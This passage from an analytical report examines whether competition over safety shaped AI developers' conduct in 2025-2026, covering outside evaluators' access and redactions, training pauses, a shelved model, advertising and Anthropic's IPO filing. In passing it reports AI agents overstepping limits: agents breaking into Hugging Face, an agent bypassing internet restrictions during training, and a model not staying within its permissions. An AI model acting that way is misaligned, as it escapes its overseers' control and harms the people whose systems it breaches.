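| Talking to staff | Anthropic describes embedded evaluators as speaking directly to employees | OpenAI pre-approves employees, and Apollo must involve the company before a substantive talk with anyone else |
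| Control over findings | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Explaining the limits | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee said that managers had skipped a safety test and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo couldn't report the claim without other evidence. It could still report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

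Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

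Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI describes METR's assessment as less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's own description supports this criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment. He thinks Goodfire's work looks more like a contract to help OpenAI's researchers, who are its main audience.

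Anthropic's arrangements with evaluators also have limits. Only METR has the most open of the company's three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators.

A separate METR review of Anthropic, which began before the September pledge and was published in November, shows how much redactions can hide. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and say which evidence was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. He may be right, but a company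 could use the same argument to hide embarrassing facts.

OpenAI had other reasons to accept assessors besides matching Anthropic. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in late September several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord that asked for outside auditors. OpenAI linked its November programme to that accord, and Mowshowitz points out that it didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. California also sued OpenAI that week over its safety record, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit came too late to explain a programme OpenAI had been planning since September, though managers may have expected it.

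Altman endorsed Amodei's proposal the same day, more than two weeks before the accord. So Anthropic's example probably affected what OpenAI promised and when, while the break-in and the government made the promise harder to drop. By December, Anthropic had begun to carry out its pledge, and OpenAI had carried out a weaker version of its own.

### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI stopped some training twice in the two months after the Hugging Face attack became public. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for models it was preparing to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause most other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI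 pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

These pauses followed specific failures. Some lasted only a few weeks and may have cost little revenue, but they stopped work that the companies wanted to do. OpenAI said it would resume the work it stopped in September only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. In November it offered METR evidence from its largest reinforcement-learning run so far, but this doesn't show whether the run came before or after the pause.

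OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing a Wall Street Journal story. OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety one, since a business wouldn't want to give its files and passwords to an agent that ignores instructions.

Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported his call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after his essay.

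METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own index of benchmark results had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure shows how quickly Anthropic was moving when Amodei asked others to slow down. It doesn't show that Anthropic sped up after his call, because most of that period came before it.

### Values in advertising

Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts in February 2026 showed people asking a chatbot for personal advice and getting a sales pitch in the middle of the answer. Altman replied that the adverts were funny but dishonest, because OpenAI would never put adverts inside answers that way. He added that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, while ChatGPT was free to far more people. His reply also appealed to values, since adverts can pay for a service that poorer users could not otherwise afford.

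OpenAI still began testing adverts in ChatGPT the day after the game, labelling them and keeping them separate from the answers. Anthropic's advertising may have won customers, but it didn't lead its main rival to adopt the same standard. Anthropic also gave up relatively little revenue by making the promise, since most of its revenue comes from businesses. OpenAI would have given up much more because it has hundreds of millions of free users.

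xAI took the opposite approach. When it launched Grok in 2023, it advertised that the assistant would answer "spicy questions" that other systems rejected. OpenAI moved in that direction in October 2025, when Altman announced plans to allow erotica for verified adults, on the principle of treating adults like adults. The company later postponed the feature. Competition for users who want fewer restrictions may have influenced him, but he said that better protections for vulnerable users had made it possible to relax the rules.

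Governments limited what xAI could let Grok do. In January 2026, after users flooded X with sexualised images of real people made with Grok, regulators in several countries opened investigations or blocked the assistant. xAI then restricted the editing of such images. Public anger probably contributed, but an investigation or a ban threatens a company more directly than a fall in its net trust score.

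### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file a prospectus describing its business and its risks before it can sell shares to the public. False statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so it is often franker than an advert. But lawyers also list unlikely risks for protection, so the length of the list doesn't show how worried the managers are.

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risks take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, or 28%. Risks take up about 14% of the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a prospectus yet.

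Anthropic said in an earlier draft of its IPO filing that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, but also that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Both statements can be true if customers reward safety by less than it costs. The draft left out how much Anthropic spends on safety. The company had said separately that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in one sample week in July.

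Anthropic also told investors that new models bring in much of its business, and that a leading developer has to keep releasing them in a "continuous and overlapping cadence". This is hard to reconcile with slowing down. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the public version to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI.

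According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns in its public filing that a serious safety incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, even if Anthropic's own models caused no harm. A careful developer would then lose some of the customers it had won by being careful. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to help its rivals become safer, but it also makes care less profitable when they refuse.

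Anthropic tells investors that other AI companies may not adopt similar safety measures, so it doesn't assume there will be a race to the top. It also lists as a risk that people may disagree with its public positions or with its failure to take one, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The Pentagon dispute had shown that a company can attract consumers by taking a position and still lose a government contract over it.

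### Which pressures changed developers' behaviour

| Date | What happened | Best alternative to competition on values or safety | State by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival's were weaker | General pressure to release faster | No announced use | Preparation for a race to the bottom |
| July 2025 and February 2026 | Google and OpenAI accepted military contracts | Government demand and revenue | OpenAI amended its contract | Refused work can move to a rival, but no clear evidence of lower standards |
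| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause pledge | Laws that enforce published promises | No sign that it has returned | Strongest evidence of a race to the bottom |
| February 2026 | Anthropic advertised Claude as free of adverts | A business that depends little on free users | OpenAI introduced adverts anyway | No race to the top |
| March 2026 | OpenAI tightened its Pentagon contract | Staff and press criticism | Wording added, but its effect is unknown | Customers may have helped |
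| August and September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training | Break-ins and escaped agents | OpenAI restarted its largest run in August, but it's unclear when the September pause ended | Little evidence for either race |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | The October release did not go ahead, and later plans are unclear | Little evidence for either race |
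| September to November 2026 | OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on evaluators | The Hugging Face attack and the White House accord | Partly kept | Strongest evidence of a race to the top |

Customers are a plausible main cause of only one of these changes, the amendment to OpenAI's Pentagon contract, and they weren't acting alone. In the two cases that best fit the race arguments, the companies seem to have been watching each other more than their users. OpenAI matched a promise about evaluators that few ChatGPT users would have known about, and Anthropic gave up a pledge because other developers might not pause.

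Employees had more direct influence than customers in at least one case. Amodei called for a slowdown after researchers had left Anthropic and spoken publicly about the dangers of AI, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. But getting involved can be risky for staff. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. If employees fear for their jobs, evaluators will learn less from them, however much access the contract allows.

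Pressure from the press is hard to separate from pressure from government because news reports often lead officials to act. Anthropic announced more open terms only days after Reuters reported that it wanted control over publication, but METR had also been bargaining for those terms. Similarly, the White House accord made it harder for OpenAI to abandon outside assessors, but Altman had already promised to use them.

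The March amendment is the hardest case, since customers, employees and journalists all objected within the same few days. Managers' messages from that weekend could show whether they discussed cancelled subscriptions, resignations or the wording of news stories. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might reveal some internal messages, because courts can order companies to hand them over. But the case is about whether OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, so the state's lawyers may have no reason to ask for messages about the Pentagon contract.
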